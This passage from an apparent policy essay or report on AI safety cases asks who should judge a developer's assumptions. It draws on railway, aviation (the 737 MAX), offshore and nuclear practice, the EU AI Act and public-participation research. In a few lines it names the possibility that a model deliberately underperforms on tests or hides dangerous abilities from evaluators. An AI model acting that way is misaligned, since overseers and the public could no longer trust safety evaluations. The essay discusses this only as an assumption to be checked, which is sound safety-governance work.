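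Railways call their equivalents "safety-related application conditions". The European Union Agency for Railways' non-binding *Clarification Note on Safe Integration* (2020) explains how suppliers should pass them on. The supplier of a signalling system, for example, tells the railway the conditions under which the system is safe to operate and maintain, and the hazards those conditions are meant to control. The railway can comply or find another way to make the risk acceptable. To look for an alternative, it has to know what the hazard is, and a list of forbidden uses alone would not tell it.

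The companies involved must also agree on who will meet each safety requirement, and nobody may be given one outside their responsibility and "domain of control". Whoever receives a requirement must acknowledge it and agree to control the risk. The agency admits that this is impossible when a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a train that has no buyer yet. In that case, the manufacturer must at least identify and communicate the conditions clearly. AI developers are often in the same position when they release a new model.

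The agency also describes what goes wrong when users join too late, for example when a regional authority orders trains without consulting the company that will run them. If the operator takes part from the start, engineers can remove a hazard by changing the design. Otherwise the operator may have to meet burdensome conditions for as long as it uses the trains.

The current European standard for railway signalling, BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), has separate provisions for generic safety cases, safety cases for specific applications and the dependencies between them. AI developers could borrow this division. The developer would write a generic safety case for the model, and a customer with a dangerous application, such as the water company, would write one for that application, showing how the customer meets the developer's assumptions.

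### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to downstream providers, the businesses that build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for these businesses to meet their own legal obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can be built into, its acceptable use policy, how it interacts with outside software and hardware, and some information about its training data.

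This covers part of what a safety manual contains. A developer could reasonably disclose its assumptions of use as "limitations", but the list does not mention the assumptions behind the developer's own risk assessment. Article 53 also does not require the downstream provider to confirm anything to the developer.

| | What the supplier passes on | What the user must do | If the user can't meet a condition |
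|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (ISO 26262) | Assumed safety requirements and assumptions of use | Verify that they match the actual system | Add safety measures or choose another part |
| European railways | Application conditions and the hazards behind them | Acknowledge them and agree to control the risk | Control the hazard in another way |
| General-purpose AI models (Article 53) | Capabilities, limitations, intended tasks and acceptable uses | Nothing towards the developer | No procedure |

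Article 53 also exempts providers of free and open-source models from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk. Customers usually run such models on their own computers, so the exemption covers the models whose use developers can observe least after release. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are closer to the railway model because they require deployers to follow the instructions for use and to have competent people oversee the system.

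### The Boeing 737 MAX

An assumption can still be false after users are told about it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner followed from assumptions about how pilots would react to a fault.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Part of Boeing's fix was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

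Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had activated MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and had assumed that:

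- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls;
- trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determined how reliable the system had to be. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, a major failure could happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. The assumptions about pilots thus helped justify a standard up to 10,000 times less strict.

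Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real aircraft, the same fault also made the pilot's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Crews therefore had to recognise the stabiliser problem amid several alarms that the simulator pilots had not faced.

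The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, switched it back on, and when the problem returned, switched it off again until they landed. The next day's crew countered most of the more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes before they crashed. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

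The FAA approved Boeing's assumptions, which its own guidance allowed. Under that guidance, manufacturers could assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve unusual control forces. The FAA also expected them to design warnings that minimised crew errors, but gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The acceptance rule was therefore weak, as was Boeing's use of it, and a reviewer who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance might have missed the weakness in the rule.

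Pilots' unions and airlines had already taken part in a joint FAA and industry study that found this kind of weakness. The 2002 study concluded that the existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". In 2019 the NTSB found that better methods were still neither common nor required.

Before the first crash, most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS. In 2020, an investigation by the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had asked to remove it from the flight crew manual and that the FAA had agreed. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that added a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction to switch off the electric motor and leave it off.

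Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed those switches and apparently used them, according to the flight data. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that the electric motor was on again about half a minute before the crash, and that MCAS lowered the nose once more. These findings were preliminary, and the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions in its report. Still, this crew apparently knew of the procedure and could not save the aircraft.

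The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe such systems and what to do when they malfunction, which gives pilots better information but no vote on the safety assessment.

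Many arguments for the safety of AI systems depend on the assumption that a person will notice a mistake and step in. A water company could test this by slipping 50 wrong doses into its engineer's review queue over a few months, on ordinary working days, with a block that stops them from reaching the pumps. If the engineer caught 40, the developer would know that this safeguard misses about one error in five. Asking people whether they would step in would not be enough, because most would sincerely say yes.

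### Offshore workers and safety cases

Britain has given one group of users, offshore oil and gas workers, a legal right to be consulted on safety cases. They operate the equipment and would be among the first to die if a safety case were wrong. After a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* let workers elect safety representatives by secret ballot. The government later amended the regulations to cover safety cases.

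A representative may read the whole safety case, receive a written summary and obtain copies of any parts needed for the job. The company must consult representatives while it prepares the safety case, and employers pay for their training and time off. A company that breaks these rules commits an offence. Under the regulations, representatives' functions impose no duty on them, so a representative who fails to spot a false assumption isn't legally to blame for it.

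*Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that in 2005 the government extended the duty to reviews and revisions of the safety case. The government also required each safety case to summarise how the company had consulted the representatives. *Particulars to be included in a safety case*, part of the 2015 regulations, still requires this summary and extends it to any worker involvement.

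The evidence on how well this works is mixed. HSE inspected 41 installations in 2010 and found satisfactory compliance on 23, according to SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011). Representatives felt they had been informed rather than consulted in 13 cases, and in another 10 they said consultation could be better. An official of the offshore workers' union complained that companies had had 22 years to get it right. The inspectors also noted "limited use of powers" by the representatives, as quoted in the TUC's *Many offshore firms still fail consult workers*.

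Training was part of the problem, as some representatives had not received even the basic course. An expert panel led by Geoffrey Maitland of Imperial College London later concluded that the industry would benefit more from representatives if their training went beyond the legal minimum, SHP reported. Thirty years after the regulations came into force, some representatives still felt isolated and were afraid to report problems, according to Energy Voice's *New guidelines to give North Sea safety reps purpose and direction*.

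Some evidence also suggests that consultation helps. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005), in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, reviewed earlier research and carried out case studies in two sectors. They concluded that safety arrangements are likely to have better outcomes when workers are represented and consulted than when management runs them alone. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, found that most of the companies, safety representatives and regulators who responded considered safety cases the most effective way to control major offshore hazards. But safety cases kept growing, which made them less usable. This makes consultation harder, because a representative with a few days of training can't do much with a document that specialists struggle to read.

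The offshore record shows that workers can see an entire safety case without the system coming to a halt. It also shows that a right to be consulted achieves little if the people consulted lack training, or if the company can satisfy the rule by telling them what it has already decided. None of this evidence measures how often a representative's objection changed an assumption in a safety case, or whether such changes prevented accidents.

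### Objections to giving users a say

Frontier models have too many users for a developer to consult them all, and many use a model only for email or homework. Offshore workers, who are also too numerous to consult individually, elect one representative for each group of up to 40, but AI users share no workplace and have no such elections. A developer could instead consult a panel of business customers, chosen partly by someone other than the developer so that it doesn't consist only of satisfied clients. The developer could then require confirmation only from customers whose use is risky.

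Confirmations from customers also prove less when there are many customers. If 10,000 customers each have a 99.9% chance of keeping a required safeguard in place, about 10 will still fail to do so. If their failures are independent, the chance that every customer complies is less than 1 in 20,000. When one failure could cause a catastrophe, a safety case should therefore never depend on all customers doing what they promised. Where the harm grows with the number of failures, the developer can plan for 10 failures and check a sample of customers to test that estimate.

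A second difficulty is that the water company's engineers lack the AI expertise to judge whether a model deliberately underperformed on a test. But they know better than anyone at the developer how their control room works on a night shift. Their lack of expertise is a reason to limit which assumptions they judge, much as a train operator judges the conditions for running a train but not the design of its circuits.

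Users may also want looser limits than the developer does, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

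The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a court in California had found a parallel designation under another law unconstitutional, as retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Whoever is right in law, the government, a powerful customer, objected both to conditions of use and to the developer's continuing influence over the product. A safety case that relies on the developer being able to update or withdraw a model would not hold for a customer who rejects that influence.

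Ordinary businesses can have incentives similar to the Pentagon's, even without its unusual powers. A company that saves money by removing human review gains from a looser condition, while other people may bear much of the risk. Offshore workers, by contrast, would themselves suffer from a bad safety case. Users' views on how strict a limit should be therefore deserve less weight when someone else would be hurt.

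The most serious objection is that developers could use the handover to avoid responsibility. A developer could put 200 conditions in a manual, ask customers to click "I agree" and blame them for any accident. Long lists of conditions are hard to manage, and ambiguous conditions can lead users to leave out measures the supplier intended. The railway rule is a good defence against this. A developer should not be able to assign a condition to a customer who lacks the knowledge, access or authority to meet it. If a customer says it can't meet a condition, the developer should have to change the product, narrow the permitted use or find another safeguard.

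### Which assumptions belong to users

Downstream users should confirm assumptions about things they control and can observe. They should be told about assumptions they can't check that affect how they should use the model. They should not be able to accept an assumption on behalf of other people who would be harmed if it were false.

| Assumption | Role of the user |
|---|---|
| An engineer reviews every change before it takes effect | Confirm, with a test of how many errors the engineer catches |
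| The model has no access to the pumps or the internet | Confirm, and report any change |
| Only trained staff use the system | Confirm, and report any change |
| The developer tested the model with certain tools and not with others | Be told before buying |
| The safety case allows for one year of improvement | Be told, with a warning when the allowance runs out |
| The developer's monitoring catches most attempts at misuse | Be told, including the known gaps |
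| The model did not hide dangerous abilities during tests | Be told; the developer and external evaluators assess it |
| A given yearly risk of mass deaths is tolerable | None beyond that of other members of the public |

A customer's confirmation should be specific and should expire. A reviewer can check a statement like "two named engineers approve all dosing changes, and we last tested this in March," but not "we use the model responsibly." The customer should confirm again when it connects a new tool or changes who supervises the model. The developer should explain which hazard each condition controls, so that a customer with a better safeguard can propose it.

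For assumptions of this kind, the developer or other body writing the acceptance rule should also consult users as it writes. Users can point out conditions that nobody will follow, ideally before the developer has built a product that depends on those conditions. A customer that refuses a condition can veto only its own use of the model. Consumers who use a chatbot at home shouldn't have to confirm anything, because a developer that sells to the general public has to expect careless use.

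Users cannot accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. A water company's signature may show that an engineer will be on duty, but the company can't decide for the town's residents how much risk of being poisoned is acceptable.

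## Should civil society and the public have a say?

Most of the people who would suffer from a false assumption in a frontier model's safety case, like the water company's customers, didn't build, test or choose the model. Civil society organisations, such as unions and advocacy groups, could speak for them, or the people affected could speak for themselves in hearings, panels and surveys. Governments have used all of these methods for environmental and nuclear risks, and most of the evidence about them comes from those areas.

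### Three arguments for lay participation

In a 1990 article, *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk*, Daniel Fiorino of the US Environmental Protection Agency gave three arguments for letting ordinary people take part in decisions about risk. He called them normative, substantive and instrumental.

The normative argument for public involvement is that in a democracy people are entitled to influence decisions about the risks they bear. Suppose a developer assumes that its model will not become dangerous within a year of release. If the assumption is false, people who have never heard of the model may die. They have a claim to influence how much doubt the developer may tolerate, because the answer depends on how much weight their deaths are given (the problem of inductive risk). But the argument doesn't show that they can predict how software will develop over that year, so it supports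 giving them a say in setting that limit but not in estimating how likely the assumption is to be false.

The substantive argument is that lay people know things that experts miss. A safety case might assume that a region's hospitals could treat 500 poisoned people, so a chemical attack planned with the model's help would cause few deaths. A nurses' union could tell the developer how many beds are free on a winter weekend, but it would have nothing to add on whether the model deliberately underperformed in a test. The argument is strong for assumptions about workplaces, public services and recovery from harm, but weak for assumptions about what happens inside a model.

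The instrumental argument is that people trust decisions more when the public has taken part in them. A developer that discusses its assumptions openly might face less opposition and fewer lawsuits. But trust is only worth having if the assumptions deserve it, and a developer could try to win trust without improving anything.

### Evidence from environmental decisions

Critics of public participation worry that it sacrifices technical quality to political convenience. Beierle (2002) examined this concern in *The Quality of Stakeholder‐Based Decisions*, using 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions, such as cleaning up contaminated land or managing a river. According to Beierle's 2000 working paper of the same title, the researchers screened more than 1,800 case studies and coded over 100 features of each one they kept. They practised coding the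 same cases until pairs of researchers agreed on at least two thirds of the codes.

They could score the quality of the outcome in 172 cases, and 117 of these scored high. Participants supplied information that the agency would otherwise have lacked in 49 of the 58 cases with evidence on this point. They contributed to the technical analysis in 44 of 70. The more demanding forms of participation did better:

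| Form of participation | Cases scoring high on outcome quality |
|---|---|
| Public meetings and hearings | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 26 of 41 (63%) |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 37 of 54 (69%) |
| Negotiation or mediation | 38 of 47 (81%) |

During the clean-up of the Lipari Landfill in New Jersey in the early 1980s, the EPA tightly controlled the agenda at public meetings. Residents had little technical help and contributed little to the decisions. By contrast, at Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, a citizens' committee worked with outside consultants for two years and agreed on a clean-up plan. The Department of Energy credited the plan with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion.

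The study did not compare these decisions with similar ones made without the public. The researchers often had to rely on what participants or the case's author thought would otherwise have happened. Case authors may also prefer to write about successes, although Beierle found that this had little effect on the main conclusions. Most of the decisions were local and fairly routine.

In about 85% of the cases with data on participants' expertise, at least some participants also had significant technical training or experience with the issue. Beierle's results are therefore good evidence that informed outsiders with time and technical help can improve a decision, but much weaker evidence of how randomly chosen citizens would assess a safety case for a frontier model.

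The US National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of studies. It found that participation, done correctly, improves both the quality of agencies' decisions and their legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. Its chapter on results, *The Effects of Public Participation*, found that processes that did well on one of these goals usually did well on the other. The evidence did not support officials' fear that they would have to trade quality for legitimacy.

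One study in the review compared eight rules that the EPA had negotiated with interested parties and six it had made in the usual way. The 152 people surveyed rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But opponents challenged the negotiated rules in court just as often. The panel warned that people who are pleased with one part of a process tend to rate the other parts highly too, and that researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it.

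The panel also found that participation can produce worse results than leaving the public out. Poorly done participation "has done more harm than good", according to a passage quoted in RCFP's *Research Council* (2008). Some of the negotiations that looked most successful reached consensus by leaving out awkward participants or issues.

The review describes an experiment directly relevant to Fiorino's instrumental argument. Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a NASA spacecraft. He told some that experts had planned the mission, and others that the plan rested equally on expert knowledge and active public participation. The second group supported the decision significantly more, even though both groups ranked the risks similarly.

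This confirms that participation increases trust, but that trust may not be deserved. The people in the experiment had not taken part in anything, and the generator was the same in both versions. A developer could presumably gain support for a weak assumption by announcing a public consultation, even if no one acted on the answers.

### Contesting a nuclear licence

Under American law, people whose interests may be affected by a nuclear licence have a right to request a hearing. They have to submit "contentions", or specific challenges to the application. A Licensing Board decides which contentions to admit, hears evidence on them and rules on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, uses these boards because they are independent and have legal and technical expertise. Weinberg had this kind of hearing in mind when he recommended adversary procedures for questions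 that science cannot settle.

Once the board admits a contention, the applicant must answer it before someone who can rule against the applicant. This gives the challengers more power than a right to comment would, though they have no vote or veto.

The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey shows how public participation can affect an unverified assumption. When its operator applied to run the reactor for another 20 years, a coalition of citizens' groups challenged its plans for detecting corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor. The licensing board agreed to hear one of their objections and rejected several others. The operator then promised regular ultrasonic measurements of the most corroded part of the shell, which were not in its application. The groups argued that the measurements would still be too infrequent, but they lost. A federal appeals court upheld the new licence in 2011.

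The citizens' groups failed to stop the renewal, but the operator agreed to measure something it would otherwise have largely assumed. The groups needed expert help to achieve this. One case isn't enough to tell how often hearings improve safety, and an applicant may make such promises for other reasons.

The drawbacks of public participation are easier to see. By the early 1980s, commentators quoted in an NRC document were complaining that challengers made licensing slower and more expensive, though one acknowledged that the delays had several causes. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (March 2026) proposed strict deadlines because cases sometimes ran far beyond the existing target dates. The commission adopted a final rule that October. It aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's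 *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

Much of the saving comes from starting hearings earlier. They used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished their technical review, but will now start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. The safety standards stay the same. Under the March proposal, challengers would also have to supply more of their evidence at the start, which is harder for groups that cannot afford experts. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports keeping the public's right to raise concerns, wanted the boards to apply the admission standards strictly to late contentions and exclude immaterial ones.

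The NRC also holds "mandatory" hearings on new reactors, even when nobody objects. According to an NRC press release, in June it moved them from near the end of the review to the early stages, which its chairman said would give the public greater visibility into licensing decisions. TMIA, a campaign group, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the hearing now takes place before the safety review exists and produces no findings or binding outcome.

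People can influence an analysis more easily before specialists have finished it, but they can check it only once it is written. If an AI developer consulted the public only at the start, it would learn which assumptions worried people, but they would not find out what it did about them. The developer would have to go back to them with the finished argument.

### What AI companies have promised

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In one commitment, each company agreed to explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows the framework. These tasks correspond fairly closely to applying, writing and checking an acceptance rule.

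The commitment is weak because a company could satisfy it by explaining that it involves nobody, but a company that leaves the public out must at least say so.

By late 2026, the three developers discussed earlier had said a good deal about outside experts but very little about anyone else. None of their policies or guidelines gives civil society organisations or the public a regular role in deciding which assumptions are acceptable, or explains why they shouldn't have one.

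The companies publish far more about their models' risks than they did in 2024, so the public is better informed, but information still flows mostly in one direction. Fiorino made the same complaint about American risk policy in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), writing that officials tested ways of explaining risks to the public but hardly anyone studied how the public could respond to officials and experts.

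### Public input on AI

Some developers have tried asking the public. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most to them. One of their leading concerns was overreliance on a technology that people do not understand, which is close to a worry about unverified assumptions.

The same organisation worked with Anthropic on a larger exercise that year. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and cast over 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the result into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and found that it overlapped by about half with the one its staff had written. A small model trained on the public's version performed as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less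 bias in tests covering nine social categories.

This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. The organisers still made many of the decisions. They admitted only people who had some familiarity with generative AI, after some participants in a pilot strayed off topic. They also merged similar statements and reworded them for training.

In a related exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests. It compared their views with its rules for model behaviour, found broad agreement, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. Participants could therefore see whether their answers had influenced the rules.

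All of these exercises were about which risks matter or how a model should behave. None asked participants how much doubt a developer may accept about a catastrophic risk. That question is harder to put to people because it involves small probabilities and unfamiliar harms, but a panel could work through examples, such as whether a company may rely on an untested safeguard for three months if the alternative is to withdraw a model that hospitals use.

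Surveys give a rough idea of whom people would trust to decide. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain for a 2025 report, and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

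Few respondents can have had a safety case in mind, and they answered without hearing arguments on either side. The surveys show that many people reject the present arrangement, in which companies decide for themselves, but not how strict the public would want an acceptance rule to be. The Gallup result also suggests that most people would be content to leave the testing to experts, provided the experts are independent.

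### Who gains and who bears the risk

Another way to take the public into account is to require the developer to argue that the system is fair. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a safety case that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". Its top-level argument concerns the ethics of using the AI system. Arguments about the safety of the whole system support it, and arguments about the AI model support those in turn. Habli also co-wrote the criticism of AI safety cases by Feakins and colleagues.

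The ethical argument draws on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Its main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. To support that, the developer must show, among other things, that:

- no group bears only risk and gets no benefit;
- the system does not entrench existing inequalities;
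- the trade-offs between benefits, risks and autonomy are justified.

A safety case with a single risk threshold can hide how unevenly the risk is distributed. Suppose a system is expected to kill one person a year in a country of 10 million. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 10 million. If the whole risk falls on 10,000 people who live near chemical plants, each of them faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times higher. A threshold based on total expected deaths would treat the two situations alike. Under the BIG argument, the developer would have to explain why those 10,000 people should carry the risk and what they get in return.

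The fairness claim rests on assumptions, including ones about who lives near the plants and whether those people benefit from the system. Reviewers can challenge these assumptions with defeaters, as they can any other part of the safety case. A residents' association could supply one without knowing anything about machine learning.

Habli and colleagues want affected people "or their representatives" to understand and accept the trade-offs and assumptions, and give regulators as an example of representatives. A developer could therefore cite a regulator's approval without ever speaking to the affected people themselves. The developer also writes the first list of affected groups and may leave out people it has not thought of. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. The BIG argument makes the question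 of fairness visible to reviewers, but someone still has to decide what counts as fair.

### Objections and replies

Ordinary people lack the expertise to judge most technical assumptions about a frontier model, but a technical adviser can help them. Beierle describes a long dispute in New Bedford, Massachusetts, over burning contaminated material. It ended after residents and officials formed a forum, and citizens hired a technical adviser and took part in the analysis. An adviser whom all the participants choose together is less likely to harden their positions than a rival expert for each group. Fiorino's 1989 review describes disputes over a nuclear plant in New York and an airport runway in Boston in which people trusted whichever experts supported their side.

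Advocacy groups are not representative of the public, a criticism Fiorino made of the American participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s, which worked largely through organised interest groups. How much this matters depends on what the group is saying. If a union points out that nobody staffs a control room at night, the developer can check, and the number of people the union represents makes no difference. Its membership matters a great deal, though, if it says that the public would accept a certain risk.

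Questions about values therefore suit a randomly selected panel better, though random selection can leave out small groups. A panel of 50 has about a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If that group would bear most of the risk, the organisers should reserve places for it.

Companies could also capture the process by funding friendly groups or choosing convenient questions. The 2008 review called the power to define the questions "critical", as quoted in FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. A developer that asks "How should we explain our safeguards?" is unlikely to hear that people consider the safeguards inadequate. Groups should disclose their funding, someone other than the developer should run the panel, and its members should be able to add questions. Opponents of all AI development could capture the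 process too, by using every procedure to obstruct development. A right to a reasoned answer gives them much less opportunity to do this than a veto would.

Delay is a serious problem when hearings are held on single assumptions. Even under its new rule, the NRC expects most contested hearings to take about a year. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so it would publish two to four more during a year-long hearing on one report. A year-long hearing is much easier to justify for an acceptance rule, because a developer may apply the rule hundreds of times.

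A panel needs little confidential information to discuss a rule. Its members can debate whether a forecast should be valid for six months or twelve without learning how a company's safeguards work. But some individual assumptions depend on confidential evidence, and outsiders who want to examine them need special arrangements to protect it.

The last objection comes from people who support participation. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Her ladder has eight rungs:

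| Arnstein's group | Rungs, from the bottom up |
|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control |

Arnstein thought that participation without a redistribution of power lets those in charge claim they have considered everyone while nothing changes. By her standard, everything AI developers now offer the public is tokenism at best. Arvai's experiment strengthens this criticism, since people may trust a decision more merely because they heard the public took part.

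But a higher rung is not always better. If residents had full control over whether a capability test is valid, they would be deciding a question they cannot answer, and other people would bear the consequences of their mistakes. Consultation can also change decisions. The Oyster Creek challengers had no share in the board's power, but the operator still added measurements. However, the challengers had a right to an answer and an independent board to judge it, which an ordinary consultation lacks.

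A developer can make consultation more meaningful by publishing what people proposed, what it changed in response and why it rejected the rest. The 2008 review asked agencies for a commitment to use participation "to inform their actions", and the public could use such a record to check whether a company had kept the same commitment. If several consultations in a row led to no changes, the public would have good reason to demand more power or stop taking part.

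### Rules and single assumptions

The case for public input is strongest when the acceptance rule is being written, because the rule-writers must decide how much doubt is tolerable for a given harm, whether a concentrated risk is worse than a widely shared one, and how cautious to be when experts disagree. Developers and evaluators have no special authority on these questions. A public panel could spend several weekends on them, with advisers and worked examples, and publish its recommendations. The rule-writers should then have to adopt each recommendation or explain in writing why they did not.

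It is less clear whether a panel should have more say than this. Fifty randomly chosen people have not been elected, and nobody can remove them if they choose badly. Another fifty may also decide differently. Giving such a panel a binding vote would be premature without experiments on risk thresholds. Organisers could start by putting the same questions to several panels separately. If the panels mostly agreed, their answers would deserve much more weight.

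For individual assumptions, civil society is more useful as a source of challenges. Developers should publish the assumptions they rely on wherever they safely can, and any organisation should be able to submit a specific reason to doubt one. To keep the number of challenges manageable, the developer could require challengers to name the assumption, explain why it may be false and say what evidence would settle the matter. Someone independent should decide which challenges meet this standard, as the Licensing Board does with contentions, because the developer has an interest in rejecting inconvenient challenges.

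An assumption that puts a small, identifiable group at much higher risk than everyone else needs different treatment. General rules reflect what a whole population will tolerate, and a majority can easily tolerate a risk that falls on someone else. The people in the group, such as those living near chemical plants, should hear about the assumption before the developer relies on it, have an adviser they trust, and be able to propose safeguards or compensation. If they still objected, whoever has authority to accept the risk would have to publicly justify overriding them.

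## Should a regulator or an industry body write the rules?

A public panel can recommend how much doubt a developer may tolerate, but it can't make anyone follow the recommendation. A regulator with legal powers could enforce a limit, and so could an industry body if AI companies agreed to obey it or the law made them join.

### Two ways to regulate

A regulator can specify the safeguards a developer must use, or it can let the developer choose them and then judge the safety case. For the one-year buffer, a specific rule might order the developer to repeat its capability tests every month. A regulator that judges safety cases would ask the developer to show that the buffer is large enough, by whatever method suits the model. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches:

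| | Specifying safeguards | Judging safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Rules may go out of date and lock in poor practices | Developers can use new methods as models change |
| Consistency | Officials can check compliance fairly objectively | The result depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Cost to the developer | Usually lower, unless the rules demand useless work | Usually higher, with less legal certainty |
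| Cost to the regulator | High when writing and updating rules, low when checking | Possibly lower at the start, high for each review |
| Capture by industry | Companies can lobby over the rules | Reviewers can do favours and may depend on companies for information |
| Public scrutiny | Rules are public and fairly short | Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret |

Buhl and colleagues think the better choice depends on the industry. Safety cases are better when experts don't know which precautions work, companies know far more than officials, the risk is high, and only a few wealthy companies have to comply. In 2024 they thought most of these conditions probably held for frontier AI, and that high risk was at least hard to rule out.

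A regulator can use safety cases without having to approve them. It could collect them for a few years to learn how good developers' arguments are, or read one after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent.

An acceptance rule can set specific requirements for the argument, such as a limit on how long a forecast stays valid, and still let the developer decide how to protect the model. Two reviewers with the same evidence would then be more likely to reach the same decision.

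### How British regulators accept a safety case

Buhl and colleagues write that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a company to build or operate. The 36 standard conditions in every British nuclear site licence require the operator to have adequate arrangements for writing and assessing safety cases. They also let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) halt construction, commissioning or a modification at chosen points until it consents.

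Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation work from its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which include numerical targets. The yearly probability of accidents that kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. Between those figures, inspectors expect the operator to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They don't normally ask for further reductions once a plant meets the stricter target.

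The principles also cover unverified assumptions. ONR expects a safety case to contain doubts, but the case should "identify areas of optimism and uncertainty, together with their significance", and the operator should study how far the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

ONR can also accept a design provisionally. In December 2011 it gave interim acceptance to two reactor designs, the EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000, and published the unresolved issues, 31 for the EPR and 51 for the AP1000. Nobody could start safety-related construction until the designers had resolved them, so ONR was in effect letting doubts stand while the reactors were still designs. The EPR received full acceptance a year later. Westinghouse suspended its work for lack of a British customer, and the AP1000 did not receive full acceptance until 2017.

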